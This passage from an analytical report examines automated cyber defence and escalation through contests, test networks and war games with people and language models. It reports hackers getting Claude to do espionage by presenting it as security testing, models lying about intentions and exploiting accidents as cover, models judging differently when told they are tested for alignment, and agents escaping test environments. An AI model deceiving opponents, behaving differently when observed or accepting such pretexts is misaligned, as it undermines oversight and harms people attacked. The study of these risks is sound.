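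The United States publishes more about its military software than most countries do, so its apparent lead may partly reflect this openness. Other NATO members have done related work. In the late 2010s, a NATO research group led by Alexander Kott, a US Army scientist, produced a reference design for an autonomous agent to defend vehicles and aircraft that lose contact with headquarters. The designers accepted that the agent might have to delete or quarantine software without asking for approval, but only on the computer where it was installed. This authority is much narrower than permission to act across a whole network.

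Britain's National Cyber Security Centre runs a simpler service that public bodies use every day. It automatically blocks lookups of internet domains known to be malicious. The centre classes this as "Active Cyber Defence", a term that in Japan covers breaking into foreign servers.

Israel announced a "Cyber Dome" in 2022. Officials mostly described using data and AI to spot attacks sooner and coordinate the response, although the name recalls Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets.

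Most of what is known about Russia's automation comes from the people it attacks. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware called LAMEHUG, which uses a language model to write commands and then runs them on the victim's computer. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group that Western governments identify with Russian military intelligence. The known commands gathered information and copied documents, so this was automated spying. China set up a separate Cyberspace Force in April 2024 and says little about the force's tools.

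None of this rules out a secret system that counter-attacks automatically. A state that had one might hide it to protect the technology or announce it to deter attackers, but so far no state has publicly claimed to have one.

### How fast the attackers are

The best public evidence of automation on the Chinese side comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In November 2025 it reported that hackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The hackers got Claude to do the work by presenting it as legitimate security testing.

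Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting to breaking in, or to decide which data to take. They kept the most important decisions for themselves, as companies tend to do when they automate defence. They also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work.

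Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could verify. It also had mixed motives, since the episode was embarrassing but showed how capable its product was. Models have improved considerably since then, so a similar campaign would probably need people less often now.

Security companies supply most of the other measurements of speed. The American firm CrowdStrike tracks "breakout time", the time a criminal takes to get from the first compromised machine to another. By its count, the average fell from 62 minutes in 2023 to 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025. The fastest breakout in 2025 took 27 seconds. Palo Alto Networks found that intruders in 2024 took a median of about two days to start removing data, although nearly a fifth took less than an hour.

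Both companies sell automated defences and benefit when customers think they respond too slowly. They also count only the intrusions that they or their customers noticed. The trend is probably real, since Mandiant's figures for hand-offs between criminal groups have moved in the same direction, but the averages hide a very wide range. A defender who needs an hour to respond would be too late to stop some of these intruders but would have a day to spare with others.

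### What a wrong action costs

Whether software should act at once depends on the cost of a mistake as well as on speed. Let p be the probability that an alert is genuine. Let L be the harm that acting immediately would prevent, compared with waiting for a person, and C the harm done by acting on a false alarm. Acting immediately is better on average when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

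p > C / (C + L)

The figures below are invented, but the differences between the rows are realistic.

| Action | Cost if wrong (C) | Harm prevented by not waiting (L) | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | $200 | $50,000 | 0.4% |
| Cut off a payroll server | $100,000 | $400,000 | 20% |
| Disconnect a control room | $5 million | $5 million | 50% |
| Retaliate abroad | $50 million | Nothing | No level is enough |

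Retaliation never passes the test because it can wait. Isolating a laptop passes it easily, even with a fairly bad detector.

Detectors are often worse than their headline figures suggest, because genuine attacks are rare. Suppose a network produces 10,000 alerts a day, of which ten are real. Software that catches 90 per cent of the real ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will act on nine attacks and about 100 harmless events, so an alert it flags has only an 8 per cent chance of being genuine. That is high enough to justify isolating a laptop but far too low to justify isolating the payroll server, for which the software would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 280.

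Vendors prefer to publish accuracy figures. CrowdStrike has said that its AI tool for sorting alerts agrees with its own experts more than 98 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent agreement, 10,000 alerts a day would produce 200 disagreements, and the figure does not measure how many of those would lead to a harmful action.

Bushra Alahmadi and colleagues at Oxford interviewed security analysts for a study published in 2022 and found that false alarms were often technically correct but had an innocent explanation inside the organisation. For example, an administrator copying a database at midnight looks much like a thief doing it. An agent that can look up the explanation should handle these alarms better than a playbook, at least until intruders start planting false explanations for it to find.

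The arithmetic treats each mistake as separate, but identical software can make the same mistake everywhere at once. In April 2010 a faulty update caused McAfee's antivirus program to misidentify an essential part of Windows XP as a virus. The program quarantined it without human approval, as it was designed to do with viruses, and computers in companies, police forces and hospitals restarted over and over.

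The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 was much larger, though its software was not responding to any attack. The company sent customers a routine update to the data that its sensor uses to recognise hostile behaviour. The update made the sensor look for a twenty-first input when the program supplied only twenty, and the sensor crashed. Because the sensor ran in the most privileged part of Windows, the whole computer crashed too, and often crashed again on every restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then the update had disabled about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies at $5.4 billion.

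Withdrawing the update did not repair many of the machines, because they could not start and so could not receive a correction. Technicians had to delete the faulty file from many of them by hand. The Army might have the same trouble with IRON if its undo commands travelled through the software that had failed. A separate way to reach the machines would help. So would sending updates to a few machines first, which CrowdStrike promised to do after its update failed.

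George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, had been McAfee's chief technology officer in 2010. On the morning of the 2024 failure he announced that it was not a cyberattack, and people generally believed him. If the same failure had disabled the computers at a military headquarters during a confrontation with China, the commander might have wanted more evidence than the company's statement.

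## Machines against machines in competitions and test networks

On 4 August 2016, seven computers spent a day attacking one another in Las Vegas in the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, and the people who had programmed them could not intervene. DARPA (2016), the Pentagon's research agency, billed the contest as the world's first all-machine hacking tournament. The prizes came to nearly $4 million, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Although the contest predates today's language models, it is still worth studying closely because every machine had to attack its opponents while defending itself against them, and DARPA published the data for every round.

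### The rules of the Cyber Grand Challenge

Each machine ran its own copies of the same programs. The organisers had written these programs with flaws in them, and no team had seen them before. Over 96 rounds of at least five minutes each, the organisers introduced 82 sets of programs. A machine could attack its rivals' copies, replace its own copy with a patched one, or filter the traffic reaching it. A successful attack either crashed a rival's program in a controlled way, which represented taking over a computer, or read four bytes of secret data, which represented theft.

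Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring, which they helped to design. For each program in each round, a machine earned:

points = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether the program still worked and how much a patch had slowed it down. Security was 2 if no rival had broken into the program that round and 1 if any had. Evaluation started at 1 and rose by a sixth for each rival, out of six, that the machine successfully attacked.

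| What the machine did with one program | Did a rival break in? | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 200 |
| Nothing | Yes | 100 |
| Broke into two rivals | No | 267 |
| Broke into all six rivals | No | 400 |
| Broke into all six rivals | Yes | 200 |
| Installed a patch | No attacks ran | 0 |

A machine could attack each rival's copy of each program up to ten times per round, with no penalty for failed attempts. Patching a program took it offline for a round and let rivals download and study the patched version. An otherwise idle machine lost 100 points from a break-in and 200 from a round offline, so patching in advance was worthwhile only if it prevented at least two rounds of break-ins. The organisers wanted patching to carry this penalty because real companies also try to avoid downtime.

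### How the finalists chose

The best patching strategy depended on how many programs rivals could break into, which nobody knew beforehand. Team Shellphish, a group from the University of California, Santa Barbara, guessed about 70 per cent and programmed its machine, Mechanical Phish, to patch every program once. Rivals broke into only 20 of the 82. In *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017), the team calculates that it lost around 17,000 points to downtime. It also calculates that it would have come second, and won an extra $250,000, if it had never patched, and that it would have come first if it had patched a program only after using an attack on it that rivals might copy.

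The team's one reason to hold back an attack was that the victim could steal and reuse it. The team couldn't tell from the available data whether a rival already had an attack of its own, so it decided to attack as early and as often as possible, a strategy it called "Total War". Uncertainty about the other side pushed the designers towards aggression, though it must have helped that attacking carried no penalty.

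The winner, Mayhem, came from ForAllSecure, a Pittsburgh company. Brumley, who runs it, says in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018) that Mayhem prepared several patches for each program, tested them, and decided which to install. If a patch added more than 5 per cent overhead, keeping the flawed original might be better unless someone seemed to be attacking it.

| Machine | Points | Successful attacks | Programs that rivals broke into |
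|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 187 | 16 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 214 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 402 | 12 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 265 | 15 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 392 | 16 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 22 | 18 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 210 | 17 |

Mechanical Phish came third, even though it attacked most successfully and lost the fewest programs. Mayhem made nearly all its successful attacks by round 49 and was out of action for much of the rest of the game, apparently because it was taking too long to receive data, but it kept scoring because its programs kept running.

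A pseudonymous analysis of DARPA's data, *the only winning move* (fuzzyll, 2016), estimates that a machine that did nothing would have scored 258,500 points and finished third. The estimate is probably a little high, since some attacks that failed against patched machines might have worked against an idle one. In the same round-by-round figures, Mayhem, the winner, was about 11,700 points ahead of the idle machine after 30 rounds and about 11,500 ahead at the end, so it gained nothing on the idle machine in the last two-thirds of the game.

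Mayhem then entered the human tournament at the DEF CON hacking conference and finished last of 15 teams, although it was ahead of some of them for two of the three days.

### Whether the machines reacted to one another

Price and colleagues describe one machine that reacted to its opponents in a limited way. It generally replaced a program only after signs that a rival had broken into it, and it did so only once per program. If the new version failed, the machine left it in place because its builders had removed the code for that case at the last minute.

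Another team hid a decoy in its patches, a flaw that looked easy to exploit but that an attacker could never reach on the contest's hardware. Several rival machines attacked it. This is the contest's clearest case of one team's defence changing its rivals' attacks, and it made those attacks less effective.

After stealing the secret data, one team's attack code went into an endless loop, which used up the victim's processor and slowed its other programs. The team was trying to push rivals down the rankings, and nothing suggests that it was responding to anything those rivals had done. The organisers, who had tried to rule out flooding attacks, called the loop a clever hack. They didn't measure whether it changed anyone's score.

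Price and colleagues report no machine that attacked a rival because the rival had attacked it. Retaliation would have made little sense, since each machine already had reason to attack all six rivals. *CROMU 00094*, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's log for one of the programs, shows the second-placed team's machine attacking five rivals in round 4 and succeeding against four. Computerworld reported that the machines were applying preset policies to the code they found. Apart from the endless loop, attacks could not become much more severe, because a break-in halved the victim's score for that program and a second rival's break-in in the same round did no further harm.

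The machines damaged themselves more often than they provoked each other. At least two slowed their own services badly with flawed patches. One machine replaced healthy programs with the original flawed versions because they were performing poorly, but the cause was an unrelated program of its own that was tying up the processor. Mechanical Phish withdrew 17 of its 78 patches because they broke a program or made it too slow, although fewer than 2 per cent had failed in tests beforehand. A scheduling bug also stopped it from analysing its network traffic after 15 rounds, so for most of the game it could hardly have learned from its opponents' attacks.

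### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second contest ran from 2023 to 2025 and had no opponent. Seven finalists built systems that used language models to find and patch flaws in real open-source software written in C and Java, as *SoK* (2026), a review of the competition, describes. They worked through 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted 70 flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the totals for all the teams together in the August 2025 final:

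| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 54 of 70 (77 per cent) |
| Planted flaws patched | 43 of 70 (61 per cent) |
| Real, previously unplanted flaws found | 18 |
| Average time to patch | 45 minutes |
| Cost per successful task | About $152 |

DARPA has also published higher rates, with 86 per cent of the planted flaws found and 68 per cent patched. These rates match 54 found and 43 patched out of 63, so the organisers may have counted the planted flaws differently at different times. On the same page, DARPA says that teams found only 37 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier. ARPA-H, the government health research agency that supported the contest, reports in *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* that six of the 18 real flaws were in C and 12 in Java. The teams patched 11 of them, all in Java.

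At $152, a defender can afford to check nearly everything it runs. The contest is weak evidence about exchanges, though, because nobody attacked the patched programs afterwards and no system had to make decisions while another tried to stop it. The average patch took 45 minutes, which is quick by programmers' standards, but an exchange with thirty-second replies would go through ninety rounds in that time.

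### Learned defenders against scripted attackers

Defence researchers from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand started the CAGE challenges in 2021 to compare agents that learn to defend a network by trial and error. The second challenge simulated a manufacturer's network of 13 computers. One scripted attacker started with the network's layout and went straight for the server that ran the plant, while another explored one part of the network at a time.

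The defending agent could look for signs of intrusion, set up decoys, remove malware or wipe and restore a machine. It lost 10 points for every turn in which the attacker disrupted the plant's server. It also lost 1 point each time it restored a machine, because restoring disrupts whoever is using it. The fourth challenge also simulated ordinary users, and defenders lost points when those users couldn't do their work.

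Penalising self-inflicted damage was a good idea, and the Cyber Grand Challenge had already penalised downtime. But the attackers in the second challenge followed fixed scripts, so some of the best entries identified their attacker in the first few turns and switched to a policy trained against it. Because the attackers never learned, they also couldn't become more aggressive in response to a defence. *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the challenges also run entirely in simulation. A simulation does not show the side effects of changing a real firewall.

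### Language models on one side or both

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 contests between two teams of AI agents built on language models, each team trying to break into the other's machine while defending its own. The agents broke in 28 per cent of the time and patched a flaw 54 per cent of the time. The defensive success rate fell to 24 per cent when the researchers counted only defenders that also kept their service available, and to 15 per cent when they counted only those that also kept every intruder out. Neither figure differed significantly from the attackers' 28 per cent. More than half of the successful patches seem to have come with some loss of service, which is roughly consistent with the results from the machines of 2016. These figures count successes and failures, so they don't measure whether an agent attacked harder after its opponent did.

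COHORT tests only the defender, on emulated networks that run real manufacturers' firewall, switch and router software. Several language-model agents propose a defence, turn it into device commands and criticise the result, and the system then replays the original attack. The experiments covered 1,782 attempts across three network sizes and four kinds of attack. In 46.7 per cent of cases the defence both hindered the attack and left the network working, compared with 10.7 per cent for a single agent using the same model. Four defences layered together cut the attacker's successful steps by 52 per cent, and adding more did not help further.

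The network counted as "working" if machines on it could still reach each other and one of them could load a web page. A defence could pass both checks and still leave the payroll system unreachable. Frydman and colleagues deliberately made the attacker do exactly the same thing every time, because varied behaviour would have made it impossible to tell what the defence had achieved. This also meant that the attacker could not respond to the defence.

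The best evidence of cycling comes from *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026). They built a defender with two layers, a fast one that follows fixed rules and a slower language model that remembers what the system has already tried. They tested it against seven kinds of attack on two live networks with industrial equipment attached. If the defender blocked one route, the attackers would try another.

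One attacker used a stolen password to log in again each time the defender ended the session. When the defender used only rules, each ended session led to exactly one new login, a loop gain of one, so the cycle would have continued until somebody noticed. The language model broke the cycle when it detected that ending sessions had failed and blocked the stolen credential instead.

A rule with no memory repeats the same action, but a model that has a record of its failed actions tries a stronger one. A defender should do this inside its own network, where the stronger action is to lock an account. If the same model could act on a foreign server, the escalation that ended the cycle in this experiment might push the gain above one, because the natural next step after suspending a server twice is to disable it for longer. The experiment didn't test this, since the model acted only on the defended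 network. Boboila and colleagues also excluded attackers that change their strategy after watching the defender.

The defender's score included the disruption caused by its own actions, along with how far the attacker got and what the attacker damaged. The design also shows a problem with acting quickly. The defender checked the network in cycles and could not learn that an action had failed until at least one cycle later, so if it acted again before the next check, it would be reacting to old information.

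*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes less of a contest than its title suggests. It pairs a "Blue-Team" with a "Red-Team", but the red side is a cautious internal critic that argues against drastic action. On a recorded dataset, the system had a false alarm rate of 1.8 per cent, compared with between 8.4 and 11.2 per cent for three rival methods. Fewer false alarms could help to prevent the mistaken first response that starts an exchange, but a test on recorded data can't show how an attacker would respond to the defence.

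### What a contest leaves out

Machines in a closed contest can't hit a hospital by mistake, because no hospital is on the network. In the 2016 contest, the organisers also ran every attack themselves and knew exactly who had launched it. A state that automated its defence could hit a hospital by mistake and would not know for certain who had launched each attack.

The stakes were also lower than in a conflict between states. When Mechanical Phish broke one of its own programs, its team lost points. The finalists did not have to consider voters, allies or nuclear weapons, or whether a break-in was the start of an invasion. Scores were public after every round, whereas states disagree about how bad an attack was and keep their thresholds for responding secret.

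Contest results could make automated systems look more aggressive or more peaceful than they are. Attacks carried no penalty in 2016, so the systems attacked far more than a government would normally allow. The lack of retaliation may only reflect the rules, which gave no credit for deterring or punishing a rival. Experiments that put language models in charge of imaginary countries in a crisis add political stakes, but those models choose from lists of policies and don't act on a network.

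### A test that would measure escalation

A more informative experiment would need two autonomous defenders with limited authority to act against each other, and a third party's computers between them. Suppose Blue and Red are two organisations with fifty computers each, and both rent servers from a hosting company that also serves a clinic. Simulated staff send email and book appointments all day, so that any damage shows up as work they couldn't do.

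On its own network, each defender may take any action it can undo. Outside that network, it may only cut a connection, suspend one program for ten minutes, or take a server offline for an hour. It is instructed to keep its own staff working and gets no credit for harming the other side, so if the two defenders still end up acting against each other, the scoring can't be the reason.

A scripted intruder, working from one of the rented servers, would start half of the runs. A faulty software update with no attacker behind it would start the other half, and neither defender would know which it was facing. The researchers would record three things:

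- Round time, from one side's action to the other side's reply.
- Severity, in minutes of work lost. Suspending one person's program for ten minutes scores 10, and taking a server with forty users offline for an hour scores 2,400.
- Spillover, meaning the minutes lost by the clinic and the hosting company's other customers.

The loop gain is the severity of each Blue action divided by that of Blue's previous one. Neither side can do anything worse than cause an hour's outage, so no exchange could escalate indefinitely. The interesting results would be how often both defenders reach the most severe option and how long they stay there.

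The runs should compare four arrangements. In the first, neither side may act outside its network. In the second, only Blue may. In the third, both may, and in the fourth, both may but must stop after two replies until a person has reviewed the exchange. If the third produces long exchanges and the fourth doesn't, that is a good argument for limiting replies. Further runs could reward each side for deterring the other, as a commander might. Testing the same language model on both sides, and then two different ones, would also be useful, because two copies of one model may misread a situation in the same way.

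The number of runs matters more than it did in 2016, when DARPA held one final. If one exchange in a hundred gets out of control, a researcher who tries each arrangement twenty times will probably never see it happen and may report no problem. It takes about 300 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. At two hours a run, ten copies of the network could complete 300 in two and a half days.

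The researchers would need to isolate the network thoroughly, since in 2026 AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into real companies. They should also publish the runs in which nothing happened. A long series of exchanges that died out on their own would be the strongest evidence so far against the fear of machine escalation, at least for the agents and the three modest actions tested.

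## War games and experiments with human and AI decision-makers

No published study seems to have run an experiment like that one. The evidence on how governments would handle a fast exchange comes from studies in which people, and lately language models, play the part of governments. These players take account of allies, voters and nuclear weapons, which had no bearing on the machines' contest in Las Vegas. But few of them have to decide in seconds, and any automated weapons they command are imaginary.

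### A game with autonomous forces

The game closest to this question is in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. Players ran the United States, China and some of their neighbours in a future confrontation in East Asia. Their forces included autonomous systems, and they could choose how much those systems did without human approval. RAND reports that the speed of the systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation". According to later accounts, the clearest case began when North Korea unexpectedly launched a missile and American and Japanese systems on automatic settings fired back.

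RAND calls the report exploratory, and its finding comes from a single game. Nobody replayed the crisis with crewed ships and aircraft to see whether it would have escalated anyway. The organisers of such games usually decide what the imaginary machines do, so an organiser who expects fast systems to cause trouble may build that trouble into the game. RAND's game shows that experienced people found the sequence of events believable, but it can't show how likely those events were.

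The players' choices of autonomy level are more informative, because they made them freely. They changed the level to signal resolve. Players who wanted to look determined gave up some control over their forces at the point in the crisis when a mistake would do the most harm. The same signal would be harder to read in a cyber conflict. An adversary may notice uncrewed ships moving closer, but it can't see that a network's defences have become automatic, so a government would have to announce the change, and the adversary might not believe it.

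### How strongly people retaliate for cyberattacks

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether people treat a cyberattack as less serious than a physical attack that does the same damage. In survey experiments published in 2019, they asked American adults to consider an attack on the United States that was cyber, conventional or nuclear but had the same consequences in each case. Respondents were considerably less willing to escalate after the cyber version. Kreps and Schneider call this gap a firebreak, after the cleared strip that stops a forest fire from spreading.

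Another study, described in The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, combined a game with a survey. Players who took Beijing's part in a cyber crisis seemed to prefer to wait and see, gathering intelligence and lobbying diplomats. In the survey of 800 people recruited online, about 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent preferred escalatory offensive options. If that 18 per cent hit back 1.2 times as hard and nobody else hit back, the average reply would be about 0.22 times as strong as the attack. The figure from the historical record of restraint was 0.26. The two figures measure different things and may be close by chance, but both are far below the level at which an exchange grows.

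Members of the public paid a small amount to answer a questionnaire are poor substitutes for a minister whose capital has lost power. Even so, the findings from surveys, war games and the historical record are consistent.

A program told to respond in proportion to harm would treat a disabled power station the same way whether a bomb or a virus had disabled it. To make it respond as Kreps and Schneider's respondents did, its designers would have to deliberately discount cyber damage and decide by how much. They might not want to, because a state known to respond mildly to cyberattacks is well placed to keep small operations from escalating but badly placed to deter very large attacks. According to slides on cyber thresholds from the Hoover Institution (2020), a think tank at Stanford, American strategy needs thresholds that do both.

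### What vulnerable teams gave away

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the largest of the human games, which tested what people do when they fear that an enemy can hack their nuclear forces. Its 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of an invented nuclear state. In the first scenario, a neighbour of equal strength stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first. The organisers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions: the team could hack the neighbour's nuclear command system, the neighbour could hack the team's, each could hack the other's, or neither could.

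No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 per cent did, and all of them could hack the neighbour. The rate was 21 per cent among teams with this ability and no weakness of their own, and 11 per cent among teams with both. Theorists have often predicted instead that the vulnerable teams would be the dangerous ones, because a state that may lose its weapons has a reason to use them early. But many players on teams with only the weakness said that it made them more careful, since they doubted that their own weapons would work. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in a cyber weapon is a greater danger than fear of one. With 115 teams split four ways, though, 21 per cent is probably about six teams.

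Out of fear, many teams with a vulnerable command system planned to let lower commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to automate the launch. One team wrote that it would "emphasize dead hand orders", meaning orders to retaliate even if the leadership could no longer give any. Another told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons for either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell the neighbour about this policy. A hack that killed nobody could then have started a nuclear war, and the team adopted this policy in the milder of the two scenarios.

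This is the best experimental evidence that a cyber threat pushes people towards both pre-delegation and machine delegation. The teams saw these arrangements partly as deterrents, as RAND's players had seen their autonomy settings. Other experiments suggest they may be right. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. Leaders on both sides could therefore have a sensible reason to hand over control.

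The game ended before anyone could see the consequences of delegation. Nobody played the neighbour, and the organisers did not work out the results of any team's plan, so a team that automated its launch never had to deal with a false alarm. Schneider and colleagues also made the hacking tool far stronger than a real one is likely to be, so that a finding that cyber weapons had no effect would be convincing. Only 15 per cent of the players called themselves cyber experts, and 16 per cent nuclear experts. A real cabinet may have fewer of either, but it would have advisers to consult.

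### Early games with language models

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published the best-known early study of language models acting as governments. Copies of one model led eight invented nations, and each game began with either no incident, an invasion or a cyberattack. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models escalated, that some entered arms races which in rare cases ended in nuclear use, and that the escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. The models dated from 2023 and are long out of use, but the study still shows that a model can escalate without provocation, since this happened even in games that began with no incident.

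For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 107 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then compared their decisions with those of language models playing the same game. A 2023 player brief from the Hoover Institution, apparently for the human version, opens with China holding an exercise that looks like a rehearsal for invading Taiwan and the United States sending a carrier group in response. The players had to decide, among other things, whether a new AI weapon could fire automatically, and later in the game it misfired.

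The people and the models broadly agreed on strategy but differed on particular actions. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say only that the models can be more aggressive and that their answers change with the scenario. The weaker claim seems safer. The models were also bad at playing different kinds of people. When Lamparth and colleagues told them that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, their choices did not change significantly. The simulated advisers also agreed with one another far too readily, so their discussions had little of the dissent that is one of a human cabinet's main protections.

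### Frontier models in a nuclear crisis

Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, tested newer models in a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games covering seven kinds of crisis. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from about thirty options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced what it intended to do, and was free to lie.

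At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Nuclear threats mostly failed to deter opponents, who de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions that Payne could follow up. In all 21 games, no model chose any of the options below the starting line, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender, even when it was losing badly. If two automated systems behaved like this, each would sometimes reduce its attacks, but neither would offer the other a concession in exchange for stopping.

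Of the three models, GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. In games with no stated deadline, it was so restrained that it lost all four of its games against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, and the median of its highest escalation in each game rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. The number of games is small, and Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

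The deadline effect in Payne's game probably shows how models behave when defeat is about to become final, rather than how they behave when they must decide quickly. A model that faced final defeat on turn 15 gambled, but it had as much time to think on each turn as it would have had without a deadline. In a cyber exchange at thirty seconds a round, people would have very little time for each decision and would not know which round was the last. The closest equivalent to Payne's deadline would be the position of a state that expects to lose its access to the enemy's networks by morning.

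Payne also built accidents into the game, which are more relevant to automation. With a small probability, the program replaced a model's chosen action with a harsher one. Only the side whose action had changed knew that it was a mistake. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice. Both times it had chosen a less severe action (725 and 950 on the scale), and an accident escalated it to all-out war. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

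Some models reasoned that they could benefit from their own accidents. One wrote that the mistake "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing", because the opponent would assume both moves were planned. Gemini reasoned that an accident had made it look more reckless than it was, and that it could use this reputation to keep territory. A government whose defensive software had wrongly disabled a foreign hospital might see a similar advantage in keeping quiet, but hotlines depend on states wanting to explain their mistakes.

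### Why the counts of nuclear use differ

Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, found much less escalation. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 questions. Eight models answered each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation, though some threatened to use them in more than a fifth.

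The studies were counting different things:

| Study | Who decided | What the percentage counts | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues, first scenario | Teams of people | Teams | 0% |
| Schneider and colleagues, second scenario | Teams of people | Teams | 9% |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight models | Single answers | Under 2% |
| Payne | Three models | Games in which either side did it | 95% |

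Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it. At 9 per cent, the rate among human teams in Schneider's second scenario, 95 per cent of games would. Decisions in a crisis are not independent, and people might well pull back after a shock, which Payne's models rarely did. But much of the gap between these alarming and reassuring figures could come from differences in the number of decisions per game. Automated exchanges would pack many decisions into a short time, so even a 2 per cent failure rate may be too high for a system that makes thirty decisions before a person reviews them.

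The scenarios also differ too much for the table to show whether people or models are more warlike. Jensen and colleagues asked the model for one recommendation at a time, with no opponent to provoke it, and collected no human answers for comparison. Payne included an opponent but also had no human participants. The human teams faced no opponent and decided only once.

Jensen and colleagues' most useful finding for automation is that models often answered the same question differently. A model's five answers to an escalation question all matched only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model picked a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Real differences in doctrine could explain some of that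 gap, but not the variation between identical runs, which would make a system hard for its own commander to predict and harder still for an adversary.

### Whether these games can forecast anything

The framing of a test can change what a model does in it. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to order a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The forecasts they received varied in the chance of success, public support, casualties and cost. In half the trials he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3 with this addition, and it fell for every model. The chance of success was the most important factor for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties were the most important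 for 12 with it.

A game can also make a model less cautious. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models answered when the same choice was presented as a move in an academic game about an invented resource called "oranium". Some then recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A military agent would receive logs, a mission and a list of permitted tools, without an academic game or a sentence about human values. We can't tell from the tests so far which of the two behaviours those inputs would produce.

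Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating these studies as war games. They argue that a war game is a way to study human judgement under pressure, and that much of its value comes from hearing the players explain themselves afterwards. Games played between models produce data about models instead. Panda and Reddie are also unsurprised that the models escalate, because the models learned from published writing on strategy. Classic works on deterrence focus on threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, while private doubts rarely reach the training data.

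This is a good objection to using Payne's results to predict what a president would do. It has less force here, because part of the question is what software would do if a state let it act, and data about models is relevant to that. But Payne's three models are no longer at the frontier, and nobody proposes to connect a general-purpose chatbot playing a state in a war game to a cyber arsenal. His results are more useful as a list of faults to look for in a real system, such as refusing to concede anything or habitually exploiting its own accidents.

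War games with human players call for similar caution. Results from about ten teams that launched simulated weapons in an afternoon can't establish the probability of nuclear war, but they show which ideas occur to intelligent people in a crisis, including automating the response.

### Approval in a few seconds

Many proposals for safe automation have a person approve each action. That person adds judgement only if they reject wrong recommendations more often than right ones, and experiments suggest that people find this difficult when rushed.

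In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested how a robot's advice affects people's decisions to fire. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw a rapid series of images, each marked friend or foe for less than a second, and then had to identify one of them from memory and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave advice that was in fact random. When it disagreed with them, participants changed their minds about two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent before the advice to about 50 per cent after it, the level expected from guessing. The participants were not soldiers, and no lives were at stake.

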